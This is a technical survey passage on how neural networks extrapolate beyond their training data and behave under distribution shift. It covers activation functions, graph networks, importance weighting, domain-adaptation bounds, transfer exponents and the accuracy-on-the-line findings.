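The network's slope therefore approaches its limit at a rate of $1/t$, so the upper bound on the difference between them becomes ten times smaller at ten times the distance. The limit and the constant in the rate both depend on the training data and the direction. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range, and the predictions became nearly linear almost at the edge of the data.

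Other activation functions, such as tanh, level off. Tanh approaches 1 for large inputs and −1 for very negative ones, so far from the origin the output of every neuron in the first layer approaches a constant, and so do the outputs of all later layers. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that tanh networks of any depth approach a constant in every direction and ReLU networks approach a linear function, so neither can continue a wave indefinitely.

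Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. All three fitted the curve almost exactly in that range but diverged from it just outside. A ReLU network that leaves the range with the curve's slope of 6 continues along the line $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. The network with sigmoid neurons levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both plateaus are well above 9, the value at the edge of the data, because the neurons saturate one after another.

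The third network used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU neuron grows on one side and flattens on the other, but this network had neurons that kept growing on each side, because 34 of its 64 neurons had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. At $x = 200$ the network returned about 1,100, while the target is 40,000.

### Which targets survive

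Far enough from the origin, a ReLU network becomes linear along every ray, so it can be right at any distance only if the target also becomes linear in every direction. Xu and colleagues found that such networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. The networks did extrapolate linear functions and, with suitable training settings, the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at zero but is straight along every ray from the origin.

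A network may fail to learn even a linear target outside its data if the training inputs cover too few directions. For example, if every training input is positive, $x$ and $|x|$ fit equally well. Xu and colleagues proved that a network in the lazy regime converges to a linear target as the sample grows if the training support covers every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. With $d$ inputs, a carefully chosen set of $2d$ examples is enough, with one on each side of the origin along each of $d$ perpendicular axes. Linear regression needs only $d$ examples because a linear function cannot bend at the origin. When they held one coordinate constant or restricted some coordinates to one sign, the errors outside the data became much larger. They suggest that a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts has a similar gap in coverage.

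The target function can also bend outside the range of the data. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth exactly, but a network trained on only three of the teeth will not reproduce the other 47.

Changing the activation function changes which targets a network extrapolates well. Networks with $\sigma(t) = t^2$ extrapolated quadratics well with two layers but not with four, because extra layers produce higher powers. For periodic targets, Ziyin and colleagues proposed "Snake", $\sigma(t) = t + \sin^2 t$, and proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function along the whole line. The proof does not show that training will find suitable weights. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that training Snake networks often led to the highest possible frequency instead of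 the correct one.

### Networks shaped like an algorithm

Graph neural networks take a network of points and links as input, such as a road map, and some of them work on graphs much larger than any they trained on. Xu and colleagues explain this with the shortest-path problem. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the distance from a starting point to every other point by repeating one update:

$$d_k(v) = \min_{u}\,\big[d_{k-1}(u) + w(u,v)\big]$$

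Here $u$ runs over the neighbours of $v$, $w(u,v)$ is the length of the link, and $d_k(v)$ is the length of the shortest route with at most $k$ links.

A graph network has a similar structure. In each layer, a small ReLU network processes the numbers stored at each of a point's neighbours together with the length of the connecting link, and the graph network combines the results. If it combines them by taking the minimum, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear and therefore extrapolates. If it adds them, which is more common, the small network has to learn the minimum itself. Both designs did well on graphs like those in training, but the minimum version did far better on graphs with new sizes, structures and link lengths.

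The same approach works for inputs. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network the term $m_v(x_v - x_u)/\|x_v - x_u\|^3$ for each pair of bodies. The network already had the masses and positions needed to compute this term, but supplying it left only linear steps to learn, and errors on unseen masses and distances fell.

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for networks that take minimums and are trained with a penalty for every nonzero weight. If training on a particular small set of simple graphs brings the loss, including the penalty, within a small $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value, then on any graph the network's output for $K$ Bellman-Ford steps is within a factor of $1 \pm M\varepsilon$ of the correct answer, where $M$ is the number of reachable points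 in the training graphs. The proof shows that no network can fit the training graphs well with fewer nonzero weights than Bellman-Ford requires, so a network with near-minimal loss has no extra weights with which to implement a different rule that fits only the small graphs.

Gradient descent can't minimise a count of nonzero weights, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sizes of the weights instead, and the trained networks still extrapolated. This is one of the strongest results on extrapolation by a trained network, but the designers did the hardest part themselves when they chose the minimum of the training objective.

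### Drift towards a constant

Image classifiers often behave differently. The usual view is that they give erratic and overconfident answers on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the predictions often move towards a single constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction for someone who can't see the input:

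$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(c, y_i)$$

For squared error, $c^*$ is the average training output. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is the share of each class in the training sample, so 10% for every class in CIFAR-10.

They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The better this model did, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to $c^*$. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, but not for adversarial inputs, which attackers construct to fool a network.

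Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. A layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, and training images produce activity largely along them. Activity from rotated or noisy images lies less along these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases, the constants added in each neuron, largely determine the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to $c^*$.

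This seems to contradict the straight lines, but the two results concern different inputs. The theorem of Xu and colleagues is about inputs that grow without limit along a ray. A rotated digit has the same range of pixel values as any other, but its pattern produces a weaker response. This difference is a better explanation than the one Rocha and colleagues partly rely on, that a classifier's probabilities cannot grow without limit. Even with that limit, if the ten scores grow at different rates, the highest one eventually gets a probability near 1.

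A constant prediction is usually wrong, but a designer can make it cautious. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for not answering. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average reward of $0.1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, so the best constant choice, $c^*$, is not to answer. A network that drifts towards $c^*$ on unfamiliar inputs will then decline to answer them. The researchers say they cannot yet predict exactly when this drift occurs, so it is not a dependable safeguard.

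### Two rules that agree on the data

The no-free-lunch theorems consider every possible target, including wildly irregular ones. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show that two smooth functions are enough to cause trouble. They compare $\sin x$ with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

$$T_9(x) = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

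Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than about 0.007. The sine is 0 at both $2\pi$ and $3\pi$, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at $2\pi$ and about 796 at $3\pi$.

The researchers trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on exact values of $\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and tested it from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. They then trained the same architecture with $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$. The errors in the table are average absolute errors, as a percentage of the target's average size.

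| Inputs to the network | Error inside the window | Error outside |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Outside the window, the first network did worse than predicting zero everywhere, which would have an error of 100%. It had not learned the polynomial either. When trained on data from $T_9$, it had an error outside the window of 100.5% against $T_9$ and 154.3% against the sine. Its output was levelling off, as the theorem for tanh networks predicts.

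The second network succeeded because $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ have the same sine and cosine. The pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ is a point on a circle, and the training window covers the whole circle. Every test input therefore maps to a part of the circle covered in training, so the network only has to interpolate. One of the two features is the answer itself, so the network had little to learn. With these features a linear model can fit a wave of any height and starting point, but somebody has to supply the right period. If $T_9$ had been the true rule, the second network's error outside the window would have been 99.8%.

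Aguilar and colleagues also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights. TabPFN, a model for tables, had an error of 226.2% with $x$ as input and 0.1% with the sine and cosine. TimesFM, which forecasts time series, had an error of only 8.9% without them. But it also extended data from $T_9$ with something close to a sine, so its pretraining seems to have biased it toward waves.

### How well the data can identify the rule

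Suppose someone knows that one of two rules produced the data and uses a test to decide which. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between the rules on the training window, and suppose that each of $n$ outputs contains independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for every possible test, the probability of a correct answer under the less favourable rule is at most

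$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With 100 examples, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, this is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{10 \times 0.01}{2 \times 0.1}\right) = \Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$$

Therefore, no method can guarantee that it will identify the right rule more than 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the sine and its polynomial, the root-mean-square difference is only about 0.0015, and the same calculation gives a limit of 53%.

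The formula comes from the best possible test, which pools all $n$ outputs into a single number. The expected values of that number under the two rules are $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ apart, and its noise level is still $\sigma$. The test picks the rule whose expected value is closer, so it errs when noise moves the number more than half the distance toward the other value. Cross-validation and error on held-out data from the window use only the same information, so the limit applies to them too.

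The limit rises with more data. In the first case, it is about 95% at 1,100 examples and nearly 100% at 10,000. But if the two rules agree exactly on the window, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the limit stays at 50% for any sample size.

The proposition does not explain the 155.9% error, because that experiment had no noise and exact data are in principle enough to distinguish the sine from the polynomial. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge this.

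A small amount of data from just outside the training range can help a great deal in choosing between rules, because their predictions soon diverge there. In 300 trials with sine data, the researchers compared two ways of choosing among four kinds of input features, two of them polynomial. Ordinary cross-validation picked the sine and cosine features 81.3% of the time and polynomial features otherwise. Validation on a strip just beyond the training range picked the sine and cosine features every time. This second method requires labelled examples from the strip, and it can't distinguish between rules that diverge only farther out.

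### Tests in the natural sciences

Aguilar and colleagues repeated the comparison on problems from four sciences. In chemistry, they simulated a reaction between two substances whose rate depends on the product of their concentrations, and gave the model that product as a feature. In astronomy, they predicted the orbital periods of planets around other stars. They trained on 1,881 planets closer to their star than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested on 481 planets farther out. Kepler's third law becomes linear if one takes logarithms of the period $T$, the distance $a$ and the star's mass $M$:

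$$\log T = 1.5\log a - 0.5\log M + \text{constant}$$

The table shows the errors outside the training range.

| Problem | Network, raw inputs | Network, suitable features | Linear regression, suitable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Planets | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

The regression gave exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. This test is weaker than it looks because astronomers usually use the same law to calculate a planet's distance when they know its period.

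The features helped the networks only a little. Unlike a sine, a logarithm doesn't bring distant inputs back into the training range, so the model still has to extrapolate. Only the linear model extrapolated in a straight line with the correct slope.

In the biology task, the researchers trained small transformers to recognise protein-coding stretches of yeast DNA, then tested them on five other organisms. A model's score was the probability that it ranked a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the tuberculosis bacterium, a standard model scored 0.459, while a model with features based on the genetic code, such as its three-letter structure, scored 0.750. The model with these features scored between 0.839 and 0.960 on the other four organisms.

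The last test used microscope images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain their samples differently. A network that scored about 0.998 on new images from its training hospitals scored 0.754 on images from another hospital. Converting all images to one standard staining, using a model of how dyes absorb light, raised this to 0.984. Standardising each colour channel within each image raised it to 0.987, so the improvement did not require modelling the dyes.

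### Correct features are not enough

Aguilar and colleagues tested when a network fails even with the right features. They built artificial targets that are periodic in each of $d$ coordinates and gave the network the correct sine and cosine of every coordinate. The network still had to be able to represent how the coordinates interact, and it needed about $4^d$ examples to cover their combinations, which is 256 for four coordinates and 65,536 for eight. Periodic features therefore remove the problem of distance from the training data, but the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

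Partly correct features can be better or worse than none. When the frequency was 10% too low, the error outside the window was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency and 0.554 without any features. The error inside the window was lower with the wrong frequency than with the correct one (0.004 against 0.008), so the mistake could not be detected there. In another test with four interacting coordinates, supplying the correct features for only some of them gave errors between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 when none were supplied.

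Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary but not sufficient. Their experiments give good evidence that correct features are not sufficient. Necessity is harder to test, because they also count assumptions built into a model's architecture or acquired in pretraining as features. For example, when TimesFM continues a sine from raw data, they attribute this to an assumption in its weights. A success without visible features could therefore hardly count against their claim.

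### Guarantees for holomorphic functions

Some assumptions allow provable extrapolation without specifying the target's exact form. One is that the target is holomorphic in a region of the complex plane, meaning that it has a complex derivative at every point there, which is a much stronger condition than having a smooth graph. *ANGLE* (2026) uses the identity theorem in its account of extrapolation. By this theorem, two functions that are holomorphic in a connected region and agree exactly on an interval within it agree throughout the region, so exact values on a short interval determine the function everywhere in that region.

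The theorem requires exact agreement, and near agreement is much less informative. Both $\sin x$ and $T_9$ are holomorphic everywhere and nearly agree on the window, but not beyond it. A usable guarantee also needs a limit on how large the function can become outside the data's range.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, assume such a limit. In their one-dimensional example, which draws on earlier work, the training inputs lie between −1 and 1 and a polynomial of degree $n$ approximates the target out to a distance $\omega > 1$. The approximation error is at most of order

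$$n\left(\frac{\zeta(\omega)}{\rho}\right)^n, \qquad \zeta(\omega) = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}$$

where $\rho$ measures the size of the ellipse around the training interval in which the target is holomorphic. The ellipse reaches out to $(\rho + 1/\rho)/2$ on the real line, and the error tends to zero at every real point inside it.

A polynomial of degree $n$ can magnify noise by a factor of up to about $n\,\zeta(\omega)^n$. Suppose the target has a singularity at $x = -3$, so that $\rho$ is about 5.8, and we extrapolate to $\omega = 1.25$, where $\zeta(\omega) = 2$. Each extra degree then reduces the approximation error by a factor of almost three but roughly doubles the possible effect of noise. At degree 10, noise of one part in a million can grow to about 0.01. Controlling the noise requires raising the degree only slowly as the sample grows, so the error falls as a power of the sample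 size instead of exponentially.

The main theorem of Adcock and colleagues covers functions of many variables, even infinitely many. The $m$ training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in each variable, and the test inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box that reaches $\omega_i$ in variable $i$. Let $b_i$ be large if the function is close to a singularity in variable $i$ and small if it is very smooth in that variable. If the $b_i$ shrink fast enough and, for some $p$ between 0 and 1,

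$$\sum_i b_i\big(\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1} - 1\big) < B$$

where $B$ is a fixed budget for the whole class of functions, then with high probability the largest error anywhere in the box is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1-1/p}$$

plus a term for noise. A smaller $p$ gives faster learning but leaves less room to extrapolate. The function can be extended much farther in variables with small $b_i$ than in the others.

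For one test function of 32 variables, with its nearest singularity at −3 in the first variable, the theorem guarantees convergence for boxes up to 1.343 times as wide as the training box. At 1.1 times the width, about 95% of test inputs drawn uniformly from the wider box lie outside the training box, because the extra width multiplies across 32 dimensions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound for this box falls as $m^{-0.41}$, where $m$ is the number of training samples, so halving the bound takes about five times as much data. At 1.2 times the width, halving the bound takes about 110 times as much data.

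In experiments, polynomial fits did better than the theorem guarantees, and their errors still fell with more data at 1.6 and 1.8 times the width of the training range. Ordinary tanh networks fitted to engineering formulas also improved steadily outside the training box. For a piston model with seven inputs, the error fell roughly as $m^{-0.44}$ inside the training box and $m^{-0.21}$ in a box 1.4 times as wide. The output of a tanh network eventually levels off far from the training data, but these test inputs were not far enough out for that to happen.

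The results count against the claim by Rocha and colleagues that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a structure equivalent to the true mechanism. The fitted polynomials and networks only approximated the true mechanism, yet they became more accurate outside the range of the data as the sample grew. The claim is much more plausible if the model must generalise to inputs at unlimited distances from the data.

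The theorem is some way from practical use. Its polynomial method is generally too slow to run, and its networks are specially constructed and do no better than the polynomials. Both require the size of the test box to be specified in advance. Many solutions of physical equations are holomorphic in their parameters, but a rule with a sudden jump, such as a legal age limit, is not.

### Other assumptions that permit extrapolation

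Engression, a method by Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen, relies on where the noise enters. The usual assumption is that the output is $g(x)$ plus noise. Engression assumes instead that the noise $\eta$ acts on the input, so that

$$y = g(x + \eta)$$

with $g$ always rising or always falling. Suppose the training inputs stop at 10 and the noise ranges from −1 to 1. The outputs recorded at $x = 10$ then include values of $g$ up to 11. If $g$ is rising, the highest of them belong to the largest noise, so the spread of outputs at the edge reveals the shape of $g$ beyond it. With noise added to the output, the spread contains no such information. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* extends the idea to combinations of factors when the training data lie only along the axes, and *ANGLE* extends it to outputs that are angles.

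*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) uses the statistics of rare events to handle inputs far into the tail of a distribution. These statistics approximate many different tails with one standard family of curves. The method needs no data from the test distribution, but it depends on the tail continuing in the same regular way beyond the observed data.

*Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) starts from known "anchor" functions, which define a region of candidate functions that contains the target. If a model's extrapolation lies outside this region, the method replaces it with the nearest function in the region. The paper proves that this correction never increases any model's error on the extrapolation range. The error may still be large if the region is wide, and the proof doesn't apply if the anchors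 are wrong and the target lies outside the region.

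## When deployment inputs follow a different distribution

The deployment distribution $Q$ may cover much the same inputs as the training distribution $P$ but in different proportions. This is a more common problem than inputs that lie far beyond all the training data, which are a minority in deployment. The rule from input to output may also change. Unlabelled deployment inputs help to correct for new proportions, but on their own they are not enough to detect a change in the rule.

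### Changes in the inputs and changes in the rule

The probability of an example is $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. In covariate shift only $P(x)$ changes, and in concept shift $P(y \mid x)$ changes.

Which of these shifts to expect depends partly on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) points out that if the label causes the input, it is more sensible to assume that the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same while the labels become more or less common. For example, illness causes fever. Suppose 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people have a fever. In a hospital where half the patients are ill, someone with a fever has an 80% probability of being ill. In a town where 1% of people are ill, the probability is only about 4%. This is not covariate shift, because the probability of illness given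 a fever has changed, even though ill people are just as likely to have a fever in both places.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, labelled training examples are enough to estimate the risk in deployment. Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss of a function $h$ at input $x$. The rule is the same in both distributions, so $r(x)$ is too, and

$$R_Q(h) = \sum_x Q(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,r(x) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x), y)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

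Each training example therefore counts $w(x)$ times. For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities. In practice, people estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs drawn from both distributions.

The correction can use up most of the sample. Take a region that holds 1% of training inputs and 50% of deployment inputs. The weight is $0.5/0.01 = 50$ inside the region and $0.5/0.99 \approx 0.505$ outside it. Of 1,000 training examples, about ten fall in the region, and those ten carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size is

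$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{1{,}000^2}{10 \times 50^2 + 990 \times 0.505^2} \approx 40$$

If the loss varies equally in both regions, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 40 examples. At that sample size, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is 0.21, up from 0.04.

In large samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about $n$ divided by the mean squared weight under $P$, which can be infinite if the inputs have no upper limit. For instance, let the training inputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the deployment inputs one with mean $\mu$. The mean squared weight is then

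$$\frac{1}{\mu(2-\mu)} \qquad \text{for } \mu < 2$$

Weighting reduces the effective sample size by a quarter at $\mu = 1.5$ and by four-fifths at 1.9, and from 2 upwards the mean squared weight is infinite. In *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, Viel (2026) similarly describes the general condition as allowing the deployment distribution to have a heavier tail than the training distribution, as long as it is not twice as heavy.

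Viel studies a method for estimating average deployment loss without weights. For each of $m$ unlabelled deployment inputs, it takes the loss at the nearest of $n$ labelled training inputs, and averages these losses. If the expected loss is Lipschitz and the inputs have $d \ge 2$ dimensions, the squared error of the estimate is at most of order $1/m + 1/n + n^{-2/d}$. Intrinsic dimension can again replace the number of raw coordinates.

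Neither method works where the training distribution has no mass. If 20% of deployment inputs lie in such a region, the weighted average converges to the contribution of the other 80%. If the error rate on those is 5%, that contribution is 0.04, but the true risk could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24. Unlabelled deployment inputs may show that the region exists, but they don't narrow this range.

Weighting may also make little difference for a large network. If the network fits every training example exactly, its weighted training error is zero however the examples are weighted. The weighting can still influence which exact fit gradient descent finds. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites an experiment on bird photographs in which training for the worst-off group improved accuracy on rare groups, although the network already classified all its training images correctly.

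### A bound on deployment risk

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not assume covariate shift. It applies to classification with two labels and a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ of VC dimension $d$. Given $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ in the class satisfies

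$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{D} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

The first term, $R_P(h)$, is the ordinary risk, which a labelled test set from the training distribution can estimate.

In the second term, $\hat{D}$ is an estimate of a divergence between the two input distributions:

$$D = 2\max_{h,\,h' \in \mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_P[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

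The divergence between the training and deployment distributions is large if two functions in the class the learner chooses from agree on nearly all training inputs but disagree on many deployment inputs, or the reverse. Researchers can estimate it without labels. In practice, they train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and treat its success as a sign of a large divergence.

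The third term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from a finite sample. For weighted sums of 784 pixels, $d$ is 785, and with 60,000 unlabelled images from each distribution the term is 2.2, which makes the bound useless. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 46 million images from each distribution.

The last term is the combined risk of the best single function for both distributions:

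$$\lambda = \min_{h^* \in \mathcal{H}}\big[R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*)\big]$$

It enters the proof because $h$ can be wrong on a deployment input only if $h^*$ is wrong there or the two functions disagree. Hence

$$R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[h \ne h^*] \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_P[h \ne h^*] + \tfrac{1}{2}D \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}D + \lambda$$

Measuring $\lambda$ requires deployment labels. If the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment but the correct label has changed for 20% of them, the divergence is zero, yet a classifier can have zero risk under $P$ and a risk of 20% under $Q$. $\lambda$ accounts for the whole difference, because any function must be wrong under either $P$ or $Q$ on each input whose label changed. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small, which means assuming that one function can do well under both distributions.

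Reducing the divergence can increase $\lambda$. A popular approach trains a network whose internal representation has the same distribution for training and deployment inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower bound on $\lambda$ for all such methods. A medical example shows why such a bound exists. Half of the patients are ill in training and 10% in deployment. A classifier that uses only the matched representation must call the same share $c$ of patients ill in both. Its error is at least $|0.5 - c|$ in training and $|c - 0.1|$ in deployment, and these sum to at least 0.4 whatever $c$ is.

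The bound can also be pessimistic when learning is easy. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, consider training inputs spread over a cube and deployment inputs spread over a flat slice through it. Two linear classifiers with boundaries just on either side of the slice disagree on every deployment input but on almost no training input, so the divergence term is close to 1. Yet a nearest-neighbour method with enough training inputs will do well on the slice, because training inputs surround every point of it.

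### Transfer exponents

Kpotufe and Martinet replace the divergence with a measure of how quickly training inputs thin out around a typical deployment input. Let $B(x, r)$ be the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, with distances scaled so that the whole input space has diameter 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some constant $C > 0$ satisfies

$$P(B(x, r)) \ge C\,r^{\gamma}\,Q(B(x, r))$$

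for every radius and for all deployment inputs, apart from a set of probability zero. If $\gamma = 2$, shrinking the ball to a tenth of its radius can lower the guaranteed ratio of training to deployment probability by a factor of 100.

In the example with the rare region, $\gamma$ is 0 if the inputs have the same relative frequencies within each region, because the ratio never falls below 1/50. For the slice through the cube, $\gamma$ is 1, the difference between the two dimensions. If some deployment inputs lie outside the training support, $\gamma$ is infinite. The exponent also depends on which distribution is used for training. Training on the slice and deploying on the cube makes $\gamma$ infinite, whereas a divergence is the same in both directions.

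The exponent determines how much training examples are worth compared with labelled examples from deployment. Assume covariate shift, label probabilities that are Lipschitz, and deployment inputs that are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional set. Up to constant factors, $n_P$ training examples and $n_Q$ deployment examples are together worth

$$n_P^{(2+d)/(2+d+\gamma)} + n_Q$$

deployment examples. With $\gamma = 0$, every training example counts in full. If the deployment inputs have four dimensions and the training inputs ten, $\gamma$ is 6 and the exponent is 1/2, so a million training examples are worth about a thousand from deployment. A few thousand deployment labels would then help more than another million training labels.

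Nearest-neighbour classification on the combined sample achieves this rate, and Kpotufe and Martinet proved that no method can improve on it in the worst case. Their lower bound holds even when both input distributions are known exactly, so more unlabelled data cannot improve the rate. Nobody knows $\gamma$ in practice, but a variant of the method gets close to the same rate without it. This variant obtains the label of a deployment input only if too few training examples lie nearby.

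### Heavy tails and inputs near a surface

Transfer exponents become infinite when inputs have no upper limit, even for mild shifts. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, uses an average over deployment inputs instead of a condition at every point. With $p$ for the training density, the transfer function is

$$T(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[p(x)^{-t}\big]$$

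and $\gamma^*$ is the value of $t$ at which it becomes infinite. A large $\gamma^*$ means that deployment inputs seldom fall where training data are thin. For a target with smoothness $b \le 1$ and $n$ training examples alone, the guaranteed squared error falls, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$n^{-\min\{\gamma^*,\; 2b/(2b+d)\}}$$

The second number in the exponent is Stone's rate without shift, which is 2/3 for a Lipschitz target with one input. If the inputs are exponentially distributed with mean 1 in training and mean $\mu$ in deployment, then $\gamma^* = 1/\mu$, so the shift leaves the exponent unchanged up to $\mu = 1.5$. At $\mu = 2$ the exponent drops to 1/2, and an error of 0.01 takes about $10^4$ examples instead of $10^3$. At $\mu = 10$ the exponent is 1/10, and the same error takes about $10^{20}$ examples.

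In some cases, using both samples reduces the error by more than a constant factor compared with using either alone. Take $\mu = 2$ again, with a million training examples and 32,000 labelled deployment examples. Ignoring constants, either sample alone gives a squared error of about 0.001, and both together give about 0.0003. The training examples are denser for inputs up to about 8, and the deployment examples are denser beyond that. Zamolodtchikov proved that an estimator which adapts its neighbourhood size to each input can exploit this difference. The theory assumes that each density varies gradually enough, which is true of exponential and Pareto distributions but not of normal distributions.

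Real inputs also rarely lie exactly on a surface of lower dimension. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, study deployment inputs within a distance $\rho$ of a $d$-dimensional surface, where the training inputs fill all $D$ dimensions around it. Their example is one person's handwriting within a large and varied collection of images. If $\rho$ is small enough, the effective number of deployment examples is

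$$n_{\text{eff}} = n_P^{(2b+d)/(2b+D)} + n_Q$$

just as if the inputs were exactly on the surface. "Small enough" means below about $n_{\text{eff}}^{-1/(2b+d)}$. With $d = 4$, $D = 10$, $b = 1$, a million training examples and a thousand from deployment, the threshold is about 0.28 on a scale where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Farther from the surface, the error depends on $\rho$ and on all ten dimensions.

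Wang and colleagues' formula also covers targets with $b > 1$, for which distant training examples are more informative. At $b = 3$, the million training examples are as useful as about 5,600 examples from deployment, instead of 1,000.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

These rates are worst cases over classes of problems and do not predict how a particular network will perform on a particular new dataset. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on images from its training distribution and from a shifted one.

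Plots of one accuracy against the other were nearly straight lines once both axes were transformed with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
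| CIFAR-10 photographs | The usual test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | The same objects in other lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 0.881 or 0.536 |

In the last row, the higher figure is for networks pretrained on ImageNet and the lower one for networks trained from scratch, so the relation there is much looser.

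Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but by an amount that could be predicted from a line relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, the length of its training or the number of training examples moved it along this line. Some pretrained models did not fit the line. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 images without further training lost less accuracy on the newly collected photographs than the line predicted.

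A simple model explains how a line can arise. The two labels $y = \pm 1$ are equally common, and inputs scatter around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\|\theta\|)$. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $a\mu + c\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. The accuracies before and after satisfy

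$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + \frac{c\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes and all linear classifiers fall on one line. With $a = 0.7$, 95% accuracy becomes 87.5%, and 99% becomes 94.8%.

This argument requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers have learned, and the noise to keep the same pattern of correlations. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, $R^2$ was 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as the theory predicts.

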